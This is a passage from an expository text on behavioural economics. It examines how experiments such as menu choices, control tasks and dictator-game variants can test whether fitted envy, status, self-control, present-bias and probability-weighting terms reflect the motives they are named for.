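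A negative β represents a taste for a large lead, whereas the formula c + s · R represents a taste for rank. Suppose a woman has 20 units and a man has 15. If he loses 10, her lead grows from 5 to 15, but her rank stays the same. She should pay to make him lose them if she values the size of her lead enough, but should pay nothing if she values only her rank.

People may also want rank for what it brings. In Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite's model in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth* (1992), people care only about what they consume and whom they marry. But wealthier men marry more desirable partners, so families save to overtake one another. An economist who looked only at their savings could fit a positive weight on rank. That weight would not apply to a society in which people inherited their rank, because extra savings would no longer improve anyone's marriage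 prospects.

What people say about their pay is similarly ambiguous. Fehr and Schmidt cite a study by Andrew Clark and Andrew Oswald, who estimated what each of roughly 10,000 British people could expect to earn, given their characteristics. Among people with the same income, those with a higher comparison income were less satisfied with their jobs. They may dislike earning less than similar people. Or they may regret missing the higher pay that the comparison income suggests they might earn elsewhere, which they could do without caring about rank.

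### A card with and without its name

Platinum credit cards come with better services as well as prestige, so demand for them is weak evidence that people value status. Leonardo Bursztyn and four colleagues separated the effects of the two in *Status Goods* (2018), a field experiment with a bank in Indonesia. The bank's salespeople offered some well-off customers a platinum card and others the same benefits on an ordinary-looking card. About 21% accepted the platinum card, and about 14% accepted the plain one.

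Because the benefits were identical, better services cannot explain the difference of 7 percentage points. But the services can explain most of the demand for the platinum card, since two thirds as many customers wanted the same benefits without it. Counting every platinum customer as a status seeker would have overstated the status motive threefold.

The experiment does not show why the extra customers wanted the card. They may enjoy being ranked above other people, or expect waiters and business partners to treat them better. The researchers also found that customers were more likely to use platinum cards in social settings, which fits both explanations. Or they may want to feel successful, even if nobody else sees the card. There is some support for this, because customers whose self-esteem the researchers had raised showed less interest in status goods. The word "platinum" may also have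 made the offer sound more valuable to people who did not listen closely to the list of benefits.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald removed the practical advantages of rank in the experiment they report in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001). Players first accumulated different amounts of money, partly because the experimenters gave some more than others. They could then pay anonymously to destroy one another's money, at a price of 0.02 to 0.25 units per unit destroyed, depending on the session. Nearly two thirds of the players destroyed some money, and richer players lost more.

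In the two-person formula, someone who pays p to destroy one unit of a richer person's money narrows the gap between them by 1 − p. This is worth doing if α(1 − p) is greater than p. At a price of 0.25, α must be above 1/3, the same value that makes a responder refuse any offer below a fifth of the total. The man with an α of 0.75 should gain 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.25 ≈ 0.31 in utility for each unit he destroys, so an experimenter could estimate his α from the ultimatum game and then test whether he pays to destroy money at this price.

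Destroying a poorer person's money widens the gap, so even strong envy cannot explain it. At a price of 0.25, a player would do it only if β were below −1/3. An economist should therefore record whose money each player destroys, because the total destroyed does not separate envy from a taste for being ahead.

Since the players were anonymous, those who paid could not expect admiration or better treatment afterwards. They also lost money, so neither selfishness nor indifference explains what they did. Other motives remain possible, since a player may resent money that the experimenters handed out arbitrarily but not mind a gap that somebody has earned. He may also expect others to destroy his money and want to get even. To test for retaliation, an experimenter could let only one player in each group destroy money and tell everyone so beforehand.

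## Test a self-control term with choices between menus

An experimenter can test an envy term by changing what the other person gets. But a self-control term involves nobody else, and the lapses it should explain look just like ordinary preferences. A woman who eats a burger for lunch may love burgers, or she may have meant all morning to have a salad and then given in. If an economist adds a temptation term because she ate the burger, the term so far only relabels her choice.

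We can learn more from her choice of restaurant. Suppose she decides in the morning between a place that serves only salad, one that serves only burgers and one that serves both. If she loves burgers, she has no reason to avoid a place that serves them, but if she expects to be tempted, she may walk further to the place that serves only salad. Economists call this menu choice, a choice between sets of options from which one will choose later. David Kreps introduced it in 1979 to study people who like to keep their options open. *Temptation* (Lipman and Pesendorfer, 2011) surveys its use for people who would rather limit their options.

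### Salad, burger or both

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, give a menu A the value

U(A) = max over A of (u + v) − max over A of v

The commitment utility u ranks meals as the woman would if she could commit to one in the morning. The temptation utility v measures how strongly each meal tempts her at lunchtime. At lunch she picks the meal with the highest u + v. The last term is the v of the most tempting meal on the menu, whether or not she eats it. A menu is therefore worth the u of the meal she picks minus her cost of self-control, which is the v of the most tempting meal minus the v of the meal she picks.

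Suppose the salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and the burger has u = 2 and v = 2. A menu with a single meal is worth that meal's u, because its v cancels out, so the salad alone is worth 5 and the burger alone 2. When both are available, u + v is 5 for the salad and 4 for the burger, so she eats the salad. The menu is worth 5 − 2 = 3, which is 2 less than the salad alone because she has to resist the burger. If the burger's v is 4 instead, its u + v rises to 6, so she eats it, and the menu is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as the burger alone.

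| | Salad only | Both | Burger only | Lunch when both are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted, resists (burger's v = 2) | 5 | 3 | 2 | Salad |
| Tempted, gives in (burger's v = 4) | 5 | 2 | 2 | Burger |
| Prefers salad, not tempted | 5 | 5 | 2 | Salad |
| Loves burgers (u = 2 for salad, 5 for burger) | 2 | 5 | 5 | Burger |

Two of these women eat salad and two eat burgers, but each ranks the three menus differently. Their choice of meal depends only on the sum u + v, which in the first row is 5 for the salad and 4 for the burger. A woman who slightly prefers salad (u = 5, against 4 for the burger) and feels no temptation would have the same sums. So would a woman who thinks she ought to eat the burger (u = 4, against 0 for the salad) but finds the salad irresistible (v = 5, against 0 for the burger). All three would eat the salad, so we couldn't tell them apart by what they eat.

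The menus separate u from v. The single-meal menus show u. If the woman resists, the strength of the temptation is how much adding the burger lowers the menu's value, here 5 − 3 = 2. If she gives in, the menus show only that the temptation is at least 3, because any v of 3 or more for the burger produces the same values of 5, 2 and 2.

Gul and Pesendorfer derive the formula from rankings of menus, in keeping with their later view that only choices count as evidence. They prove that the formula can represent a ranking exactly when the ranking meets four conditions. Three of them adapt the usual conditions for expected utility to menus of gambles. The fourth, set betweenness, concerns temptation. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she must like the combined menu no more than A and no less than B.

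The model can therefore be wrong about her. There are 13 ways to rank the three lunch menus, including ties, and set betweenness allows seven. It rules out ranking the menu with both meals above each single-meal menu, as she might if she didn't know what she would feel like eating. It also rules out ranking that menu below each single-meal menu, as she might if she expected to eat the burger and feel guilty about passing up the salad.

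The formula also implies that, of the items she resists, only the most tempting one lowers the menu's value. Suppose the restaurant that serves both meals adds a sundae with u = 0 and v = 4. She still eats the salad, but resisting now lowers her utility by 4, so the menu is worth 1. Taking the burger off this menu would not change its value. If she would pay to have it removed, the formula is wrong about her. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might add up, but exclude the possibility to stay close to the standard model.

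### A temptation that she would resist anyway

Present bias is another explanation for giving in. Suppose β = 0.8 and δ = 1 in the beta formula, and money is treated as utility. A person who can have 100 today or 110 tomorrow compares 100 with 0.8 × 110 = 88 and takes the 100. If the choice is between 100 in 30 days and 110 in 31 days, she compares 80 with 88 and prefers the 110. If she is asked again on day 30, she will take the 100. Economists call this a preference reversal too, although the date has changed rather than the way of asking.

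Suppose the burger gives her 6 units of utility at once but lowers her utility by 4 later, while the salad gives her 1 at once and 4 later. In the morning, all of these effects are in the future, so β scales every term equally and she ranks the salad (1 + 4 = 5) above the burger (6 − 4 = 2). At lunch, the burger is worth 6 − 4β and the salad 1 + 4β. If β = 0.5, the burger is worth 4 and the salad 3, so she eats the burger. If β = 0.8, the burger is worth 2.8 and the salad 4.2, so she eats the salad.

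If the woman with β = 0.5 foresees this, she values the menu with both meals at only 2 and would pay to have the burger removed. The woman with β = 0.8 will eat the salad anyway, so she values the menu at 5 and would pay nothing to remove the burger. No β gives this menu a value of 3. A present-biased person cares only about what she ends up eating, so removing a temptation helps her only if she would have given in to it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, removing it also helps a person who would have resisted, because it spares her the effort of resisting.

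Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, uses smoking bans to illustrate the practical difference between the two accounts. Both imply that a ban benefits smokers who are trying to quit, but only Gul and Pesendorfer's implies that it also benefits former smokers who would not have smoked even without the ban. In their model, the woman's tastes do not change between morning and lunch, so she is clearly better off without the temptation. With present bias, one must decide whether her morning or lunchtime ranking should count.

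The contrast holds only for a person who predicts her own behaviour correctly and with certainty. A woman with β = 0.5 who wrongly believes that she will resist ranks the menus as an untempted person would, and then eats the burger. So a woman who avoids no restaurant may still be present-biased. Uncertainty causes the opposite problem. A woman who expects to give in two times out of three values the menu with both meals at 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 2 = 3, the same as a woman who always resists but loses 2 units of utility by doing so.

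### A planner and a doer

This coincidence is quite general. Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, show that Gul and Pesendorfer's ranking of menus also follows from a conflict between two parts of a person, a planner and a doer, which they take from an older model by Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin. The planner cares about u + v, and the short-sighted doer cares only about v. At lunch each spends effort to get its way, and each wins with probability equal to its share of the total effort.

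In the example, the doer gains 2 if the woman eats the burger rather than the salad, because the burger's v is higher by 2. The planner gains only 1 if she eats the salad, because u + v is 5 for the salad and 4 for the burger. When each responds optimally to the other, the doer exerts 4/9 of a unit of effort and the planner 2/9, so she eats the burger two times out of three. In the morning the woman judges the menu by the expected u of her meal, which is again 3. She doesn't subtract the effort, so in this story the only drawback of the longer menu is the risk of eating the burger.

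Under both explanations, the menu with both meals is worth 2 units less than the menu with only salad. Gul and Pesendorfer attribute the loss to the strain of resisting temptation, while Bénabou and Pycia attribute it to a 2/3 chance of losing 3 units. The two explanations give every menu the same value, so choices between menus can't show which is right.

Her choice at lunch can help distinguish the two models, because she always eats the salad in Gul and Pesendorfer's and usually eats the burger in Bénabou and Pycia's. But always eating the salad would be evidence only against Bénabou and Pycia's particular contest between selves. It would also fit two selves who agree, without conflict, to maximize u + v. Dekel and Lipman, cited by Toussaert, later proved a broader equivalence. They showed that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits a person who never resists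 temptation but doesn't know in advance what will tempt her. An economist who wants to say that resisting temptation lowers utility therefore needs to know how the same person ranks the menus, what she expects to choose, and what she then chooses.

### Paying not to be offered a story

Toussaert collected all three from 120 people at New York University. Each participant first wrote down an incredible or strange event from their own life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter read it in front of everyone with visible surprise. The participants then learned about a tedious task, in which they would watch a four-digit number that changed every second for up to an hour. At five random moments they would have to type the last number they had seen, for $2 per correct answer. Anyone who read the story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers.

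Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, the story for certain, and the freedom to decide during the task. Half of the time, the experimenter ignored the ranking and let the participant decide during the task. Otherwise, participants were more likely, but not certain, to get a menu they ranked higher. Toussaert could therefore see how people behaved when they had a choice they had asked not to have.

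| Ranking of the menus | What it suggests | People |
|---|---|---|
| No story, then free choice, then story | Tempted, expects to resist | 43 |
| No story, then free choice and story tied | Tempted, expects to give in | 3 |
| No story and free choice tied, then story | Not tempted | 11 |
| Free choice above both others | Likes to keep the choice open | 41 |
| No story, then story, then free choice | Would feel guilty | 8 |
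| Story, then free choice, then no story | Wants to read, fears working instead | 5 |
| Other rankings | | 9 |

Set betweenness did badly as a universal rule, since at least 49 people violated it, mostly because they liked to keep the choice open. Between 52% and 59% satisfied it, depending on whether the nine unlisted rankings do, compared with the 54% expected if people picked one of the 13 rankings at random. But 36% of participants had the ranking that costly self-control predicts, against 8% expected from random picking. This was by far the most common ranking, though uncertainty about giving in can also produce it. Only 2.5% had the ranking that standard present bias predicts for somebody who wants to be rid of a temptation.

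Ranking menus requires no sacrifice, so Toussaert also asked participants how much money they would give up, or how many extra minutes they would work, to get a higher-ranked menu. If participants are counted as indifferent unless they would give up some money or time, the group with the self-control ranking shrinks from 43 to 28, still three times what chance would produce. The untempted group grows from 11 to 36, and the share who satisfy set betweenness rises to between 69% and 75%.

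Almost all of the 43 also expected to resist. Toussaert offered each participant $2 for correctly guessing what somebody with the same ranking would do, and only one of them guessed that this person would read the story. Of the 27 who then had to decide during the task, one read it, compared with 15 of the 60 other participants who had the choice. Standard present bias can't explain why people who were nearly certain to resist wanted the choice taken away.

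A small risk of giving in might explain why the 43 would pay an average of 14 cents to remove the choice. Reading the story cost at most $2, so somebody who saw a 7% chance of reading it might pay about 14 cents just to protect her earnings. Toussaert did a similar calculation and found that the average payment was close to the average expected loss. She got better evidence by comparing people. Those who were curious about the story would pay 20 cents to avoid the choice, and those who were not would pay 7 cents. People who admitted to some chance of reading it would pay no more than those who thought it very unlikely. This pattern favours a cost of resisting over a fear of giving in, but it rests on 43 people.

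The self-control cost might consist of the attention it takes to keep the story out of mind. About 32% of participants who could read the story answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 52% of those who could not. The difference is only marginally significant after allowing for the fact that people who wanted no access were more likely to get their wish.

The experiment took place within two hours, in a room with no other distractions, and giving in had an explicit price, all of which probably made resisting easier than in ordinary life. In a companion study, many participants in a weight-loss challenge wanted to exclude unhealthy foods from the lunches that Toussaert would reimburse, but she did not observe what they ate. Other researchers have since studied different kinds of temptation. For example, Daniele Caliari and Ivan Soraperra published a 2025 article on planning, temptation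 and self-control in dishonesty.

### Savings out of reach

Outside the laboratory, economists usually see only whether people accept a restriction. In a 2009 study that Lipman and Pesendorfer describe, Marco Casari first looked for people who preferred $100 to a later $110 when the $100 was available soon, but not when both payments were further off. About 65% of his subjects reversed their choice in this way. When he let these people commit in advance to waiting for the $110, 61.5% did so if it was free, but only 17.9% if it cost $2.

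Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered clients of a rural bank in the Philippines a savings account from which they could not withdraw until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so a person without self-control problems had no obvious reason to want it. Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28.4%) opened an account. After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among all those assigned to receive the offer than in the control group, a difference equal to 81% of their earlier savings.

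A survey before the offer had asked clients to choose between hypothetical sums at different dates. Women who were more patient about distant dates than about near ones were significantly more likely to open the account. The relationship for men was similar but not statistically significant. This link matters because greater uncertainty about later payments or carelessness can also produce such answers, but neither would give people a reason to lock up their money.

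Ashraf and colleagues say that their results support the temptation model, present bias, or both. They could not tell which, because nobody knows whether the women who opened accounts would have spent the money if it had stayed within reach. Other explanations are also possible. The bank had clients write down a savings goal, which may have helped by itself, and some clients may have wanted a locked account as an excuse to refuse relatives who asked for a loan.

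People may also choose commitments that don't work. In another savings experiment, reported in *When Commitment Fails*, low-income clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Average savings rose a good deal, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had underestimated the penalty they needed to keep to the plan.

In his lecture slides *Temptation and Self Control*, Mark Dean finds "arguably not much" evidence of businesses selling commitments outside experiments, although one might expect this to be common if so many people find it hard to resist temptation. He also notes that behavioural economists invented most of the formal devices. Ashraf and colleagues respond that people have long used informal ones. Americans in the early twentieth century joined Christmas clubs that limited withdrawals, and some banks near the Philippine experiment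 already offered locked boxes that only the bank could unlock. But those customers may have had other reasons for using them, so the examples don't establish how many people want to be bound.

### Committing to go less

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) is a harder test of what commitments reveal. It offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional $80 can never pay more, so a person who takes it seems to want a reason to exercise. About 49% took it. When the target was 8 visits, 64% did, and when it was 16, 32% did.

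The researchers also offered $80 on the condition that members came fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% took these contracts. Nearly half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted the contract for fewer visits at the same threshold. Some people may want to exercise less, but no self-control problem explains accepting both contracts. A woman who is sure to come 14 times risks nothing by promising at least 12 visits. If she also promises 11 or fewer, she must either go less often than she expected or lose $80.

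People who expected to go frequently thought they would fulfil the contract for more visits and break the one for fewer, so they had not simply misread one contract as the other. When Carrera and colleagues excluded the few participants who had failed a check of attention or understanding, or had chosen a clearly worse option, demand for the contracts for fewer visits fell only from 31% to 30%. They suggest that many people judged the contracts' value with considerable random error, or felt some pressure to accept what the researchers offered.

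They also measured the wish to exercise more in another way. A member who expects to come 8 times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she would pay $10 for it, the other $2 suggests that she values the incentive to come more often. Members' payments implied that they valued each extra visit by their future selves at $1.78 or more on average. But those who valued the incentive most were hardly more likely to take a contract. Some members were told how often they had come in the past and how often people overestimate their attendance. This made them value the incentive more, but it made them 8 percentage points less likely to want a contract to come more often. A person who has learned that she will often stay at home has good reason to fear losing the $80.

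This finding weakens the evidence from the savings accounts more than the evidence from the story. A bank that offers only a restriction on withdrawals can't learn how many clients would have accepted an equally pointless restriction on saving. Toussaert's participants could rank the menus in either direction, and 43 wanted to bind themselves not to read the story, while only five wanted to bind themselves to read it. Random errors would have produced about nine in each group.

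### What a deadline reveals

Some economists estimate β from when people file taxes or pay fines, rather than from choices between menus. They assume that people who wait until the last moment are present-biased. But a person may also wait because tomorrow might be more convenient.

Suppose somebody has two days to do a chore, and each morning she learns how much effort it will take that day. She does it on the first day if the effort required is below β times the average effort for the second day. If the effort is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10, the average is 5, and a person with β = 0.8 does the chore on the first day whenever it takes less than 4, which is 40% of the time. Suppose instead that the effort is 2 with a probability of 40% and 8 otherwise. The average is 5.6, and a person with no present bias (β = 1) does the chore on the first day when the effort is 2, which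 is also 40% of the time. An economist who sees only which day each person does the chore can't tell these two people apart.

Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that more days or more observations do not solve this problem. They assume that the payoff from doing the task comes from the same distribution every day and that the person either predicts her own behaviour perfectly or is completely unaware of her bias. Whatever her β, she then becomes more likely to do the task as the deadline approaches, if she hasn't already done it. A falling probability would therefore contradict the model. But if the probability never falls, then for every β there is a distribution of payoffs that reproduces the dates exactly.

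One of their examples concerns a parking fine due within 30 days. A person with β = 1 and another with β = 0.8, who face slightly different distributions of the cost of paying, have almost the same chance of paying on each day. If they have not paid before the last day, each has a just over 73% chance of paying then. A rush to pay at the deadline is therefore not evidence of present bias.

In practice economists assume a shape for the distribution of payoffs, and that assumption can determine their estimate of present bias. Heidhues and Strack took a person with no present bias (β = 1) whose payoffs were uniformly distributed, and gave the economist the true mean and variance of the payoffs. The best-fitting β was about 0.82 if the economist assumed a normal distribution, 0.76 with a logistic, 0.63 with a Laplace and 0.56 with an extreme-value distribution. Some of these fitted the data so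 closely that nobody would have noticed the mistake, and an economist could have published any of the four numbers as a measurement of weak self-control even though the person had no present bias.

Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider had the same difficulty modelling how New Yorkers pay parking tickets. They also note that Heidhues and Strack's proof assumes a fixed situation with a single deadline, so it does not cover data in which deadlines or penalties change.

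Other kinds of data also help. Heidhues and Strack consider an economist who also learns each day what the person would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. As the days run out, that option loses value faster if she is waiting because a better day may come than if she is waiting because she is impatient. In their example, the economist could still learn practically nothing about β from five days of such data. Twenty days were enough to determine β, provided the economist already knew δ. Carrera and colleagues had forecasts of attendance and payments for incentives as well as visits, and estimated that gym members had a β of 0.55 on average but believed it to be 0.84. These data are much more informative than dates alone, although the estimate still depends on assuming a particular distribution for the daily cost of going to the gym.

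## Repeat the task where the motive cannot apply

An economist who fits an envy or present-bias term assumes that the named motive produced the choices. She can check this with a control task that keeps the payoffs and the arithmetic but removes what the motive requires, which is another person who has more for envy and a delay for present bias. If people behave the same way in the control task, the fitted parameter at least partly reflects something else.

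Cooper and Kagel describe an early example from 1995, in which Sally Blount asked people for the smallest ultimatum offer they would accept. People accepted less when a computer generated the offer at random than when the proposer chose it. Envy alone cannot explain the difference, because the gap between the payoffs was the same. The proposer's greed was not the whole explanation either, because people's answers did not differ significantly between offers chosen by the proposer and offers chosen by a third party with nothing to gain.

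Blount's experiment also shows how closely a control has to match the original task. In another version, she told people in advance that they would be responders and showed them the distribution of offers. The share who would accept $1 or less from a proposer rose from under 35% to over 60%, although the payoffs were the same.

### Cooperating with a computer

Blount's computer made the offer, but a person still received the rest of the money. In games with a common pot, experimenters can remove the other people altogether. One such pot is in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, where each unit a player contributes costs that player 0.6 and pays 0.4 to each of the other three. In a 2001 design by Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr, players state how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half are conditional cooperators, who contribute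 more when the others do.

If computers replace the other three players and nobody receives the computers' earnings, a contributor still loses 0.6 per unit but benefits no one. No weight on other people's payoffs can make contributing worthwhile. Yet Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found the same types of player as in games between people. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half the players were again conditional cooperators, and Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler found much the same in 2010. The players had all answered questions meant to ensure that they understood the instructions, but conditional cooperators in the 2016 study were more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game.

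Some players may match the others' contributions because they think it earns them more money. Others may not know what to write next to "the others contribute 10", so they copy the number. When the partners are people, both kinds of player look fair-minded, and an economist would give them a large guilt weight.

One objection is that people may know a computer gains nothing and still return its cooperation out of habit, because outside the laboratory those who contribute to a shared project nearly always deal with other people. The link with misunderstanding suggests that habit is not the whole explanation, but habit could still be part of it.

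Repeating the game does not distinguish confusion from conditional cooperation. Contributions usually fall over the rounds, which could happen because confused players are learning what pays or because conditional cooperators are responding to one another's lower contributions.

### What subtraction assumes

Suppose 40% of people give in a real task and 25% give in a control where nobody receives the gift. The 15-point difference is the share of people who give because they care about the recipient, but only if confusion would lead the same 25% to give in the real task and none of those 25% also care about the recipient.

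There is little reason to expect confused people to be uncaring. If caring is equally common among confused people and everyone else, 20% of people care about the recipient. The 25% who are confused give whether or not they care, and 20% of the remaining 75% add the other 15 percentage points. If everyone who is confused also cares, 40% of people care. The experimenter sees the same giving rates, 40% and 25%, in every case.

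The 25 percentage points in the control may overstate or understate confusion in the real task. Suppose 10 of them come from people with a habit of fairness formed by dealing with other people. Only 15 points are then due to confusion, and subtracting all 25 removes some of the social behaviour the economist wanted to measure. If instead a computer partner makes people think harder about the money, then in the real task confusion may lead 30% to give, which leaves only 10 points for concern about the recipient.

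The result is also imprecise in small experiments. With 100 people in each task, the 95% interval for the difference of 15 runs from about 2 to 28 points. Giving both tasks to the same people makes the comparison more precise and shows who gives in both, but not why. But they can then more easily repeat their first answer.

### A gift that nobody receives

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. *Interpersonal Uncertainty as the Origin of Differences in Moral Behavior* (Chakraborty and Henkel, 2024, preliminary draft) compares this game with a version in which the other person gets nothing. In the real game, participants divided $100 in gift-card money between themselves and a stranger. For the control, the researchers measured how much each of the two would pay for a $100 gift card, then paid the participant an average of the two values, weighted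 by how she had divided the money. If she values the card at $80 and the stranger values it at $90, keeping $70 and allocating $30 to the stranger earns her 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 = $83.

Participants kept $68.05 on average in the real task and $67.02 in the control, and the two amounts were strongly correlated (0.71). Chakraborty and Henkel think uncertainty can explain both. People know what the card is worth to them but not what it is worth to a stranger, so a cautious person keeps more for themselves.

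The control adds a reason to allocate money to the stranger, because the participant now earns something from it. A selfish person keeps the whole $100 in the real task, but in the control she should allocate some to the stranger if she expects him to value the card more than she does. The similar averages may therefore have different causes. Participants allocated slightly more to the stranger in the control, but subtracting one average from the other would not show that generosity plays no role in the real task. The correlation is harder to dismiss, though people who like a 70–30 split might choose it in both tasks.

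Chakraborty and Henkel's comparison is more informative when both tasks change in the same way. When the stranger had earned the $100, participants kept $40.57 of it, $27.48 less than before. In the control, the researchers replaced the price the stranger would pay for a card with the price he would demand to give up a card he had earned, which is usually higher. Participants then kept $55.08, or $11.94 less than before. About 43% of the change therefore also appeared in the control, where nobody could be treated unfairly. The rest may reflect a real reluctance to take what someone else has earned.

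### Letting the dictator take

An experimenter can also keep the other person's payoff in the task and change something that should not matter to anyone who cares about that payoff. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5. Some dictators could only give, while others could also take money from the recipient. In a final version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail.

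| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after earning the money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Inequity aversion predicts the same share of givers in the first three rows. A dictator with a guilt weight above 0.5 gives $2.50, which makes the payoffs equal, whether or not she can take money. A dictator with a lower weight gives nothing in the first version and takes as much as she can in the others.

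Other fixed rankings of the payoffs do not easily explain the fall in giving either. A dictator who gives $1 in the first version would rather give than do nothing. She would stop giving in the second version only if she preferred taking $1 to giving $1. That ranking is possible but strange for someone who cares about the recipient.

List suggests that the options change what people think is expected of them. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice when dictators can only give, but leaving the recipient's money alone looks decent when they could have taken $5. The dictators resemble Sen's dinner guest, who chose his apple according to what else was in the bowl. Expectations also seem to matter in the last row, where 66% of dictators neither gave nor took, although the possible payoffs were the same as in the row above.

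List's first version had only 24 dictators, but other researchers have found the same effect. Nicholas Bardsley had already shown that people give less when they can also take. In a 2013 replication by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, the share of givers fell from 74% to 34%. *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (Abraham and Krčál, 2026) found a smaller fall, from 64% to 42%, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

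The rest of their data fit List's suggestion quite well. When dictators could only give, 36% made the most selfish choice by giving nothing. When they could also take, 32% made the most selfish choice by taking the maximum. About the same share avoided the most selfish choice in both versions, but when taking was possible, 26% of dictators avoided it without giving anything. Inequity aversion can't explain their choices unless their guilt weight is exactly 0.5.

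Abraham and Krčál tested whether the option to take would matter less if recipients chose to enter the game, as people do when they ask for help. With voluntary entry, adding that option reduced the share of givers only from 50% to 43%. They conclude tentatively that the game with voluntary entry may be a more stable measure of concern for others. The evidence is weak, because the difference between this fall and the one without voluntary entry is not statistically significant. The fall was also smaller only because fewer dictators gave when they could not take. When they could take, the share who gave was almost the same with voluntary entry (43%) as without it (42%). Average transfers fell more with voluntary entry, by about 50 experimental currency units compared with 38.

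An economist who estimates a guilt weight from a dictator game that doesn't let dictators take money is partly measuring how they respond to the list of options. She could add a term for avoiding the meanest option, provided she says in advance how it applies to new lists.

### Lotteries without risk

Researchers have also built controls for terms that don't involve other people. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) showed people sets of 100 boxes. In one set, for example, 10 boxes contained $25 each and 90 were empty. The lottery task paid the contents of one box picked at random, while the "mirror" task paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. Participants valued each set of boxes by choosing between it and a series of fixed amounts.

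Prospect theory's probability weights are meant to explain why people usually pay more than the average payout for a small chance of a gain and less for a large one, with the reverse for losses. But Oprea's participants also overvalued a certain $2.50 when it came as a tenth of $25, and undervalued a certain $22.50 when it came as nine tenths of $25. Overall, this pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion, the extra weight people seem to put on losses, was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns most strongly in one task tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.62). An economist could fit probability weights to the mirror answers, although the task contained no probabilities.

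Oprea concludes that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of valuing a set of boxes rather than from attitudes to risk. With students, more training and five times the stakes, the mirror patterns were weaker relative to the lottery patterns. They were 82% as strong for gains and losses taken separately, and 54% as strong for loss aversion.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, argue that the experiment confused people. They found that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median answer was exactly right for the mirrors but still followed prospect theory for the lotteries. Uri Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier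 experiments. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% still gave incoherent answers.

Simonsohn also points out that careless answers can produce the pattern prospect theory predicts. Suppose 80% of people value the mirrors correctly and 20% pick amounts at random between $0 and $25, which average $12.50. The average answer for the $2.50 mirror is then 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50, and for the $22.50 mirror it is $20.50. People seem to overvalue the first and undervalue the second, although nobody has weighted probabilities. The median answers remain close to $2.50 and $22.50.

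Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, objects to the use of medians. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the average mirror answers still differed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was about as strong as before. He also says that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half as participants worked through them, and only 10% consistently answered as if the mirrors were lotteries. He had not claimed that people treat mirrors and lotteries identically.

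The example with careless answers shows that both sides can be right about their statistics. It also weakens two of Oprea's arguments. He notes that about 75% of the errors were in the direction prospect theory predicts, but answers spread evenly between $0 and $25 would put between 75% and 90% of errors on that side for the prizes he used. He also cites the correlation between the two tasks, but people who answer carelessly in one probably do so in the other, which would produce a correlation too. Oprea replies that low effort is one way people respond to complexity.

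That reply matters only if earlier experiments were as difficult as his, and the much higher rate of incoherent answers in his suggests that they were not. A weaker form of his central finding still holds. Patterns like those of prospect theory can arise without risk, so a fitted probability weight may contain a good deal of error. But the 97% does not measure how much of the pattern in other experiments is error, and the typical participant who made no comprehension errors still treated lotteries differently from mirrors.

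Choices between two options may help settle the question, because random answers push the results towards 50–50 and can't create the usual pattern. The evidence so far conflicts. Simonsohn reports that George Wu found large differences between lotteries and mirrors in such choices, while Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose nearly identically in both.

### Discounting without delay

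*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) uses the same idea to study hyperbolic discounting, in which people seem very impatient over short delays and much less so over long ones. In the control task, people receive all the money immediately but must work out its value with a calculation like the one a delayed payment requires.

Suppose $100 loses 4% of its remaining value at each step, leaving $96 after one step and about $61 after twelve. Someone who estimates these values instead of calculating them, and responds too little to the number of steps, might answer $90 and $70. If the steps were months, she would seem to discount by 10% a month over one month but by only 2.9% a month over twelve. An economist who fitted the beta formula to her two answers would get β ≈ 0.92 and report a slight present bias, even though the task involved no waiting.

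Enke and colleagues found that the hyperbolic pattern was nearly the same with and without real delays. It was also stronger when they made the task more complex, and among people who chose inconsistently or were unsure of their answers. Estimates of β from choices between sums of money may therefore partly measure how people cope with the calculation.

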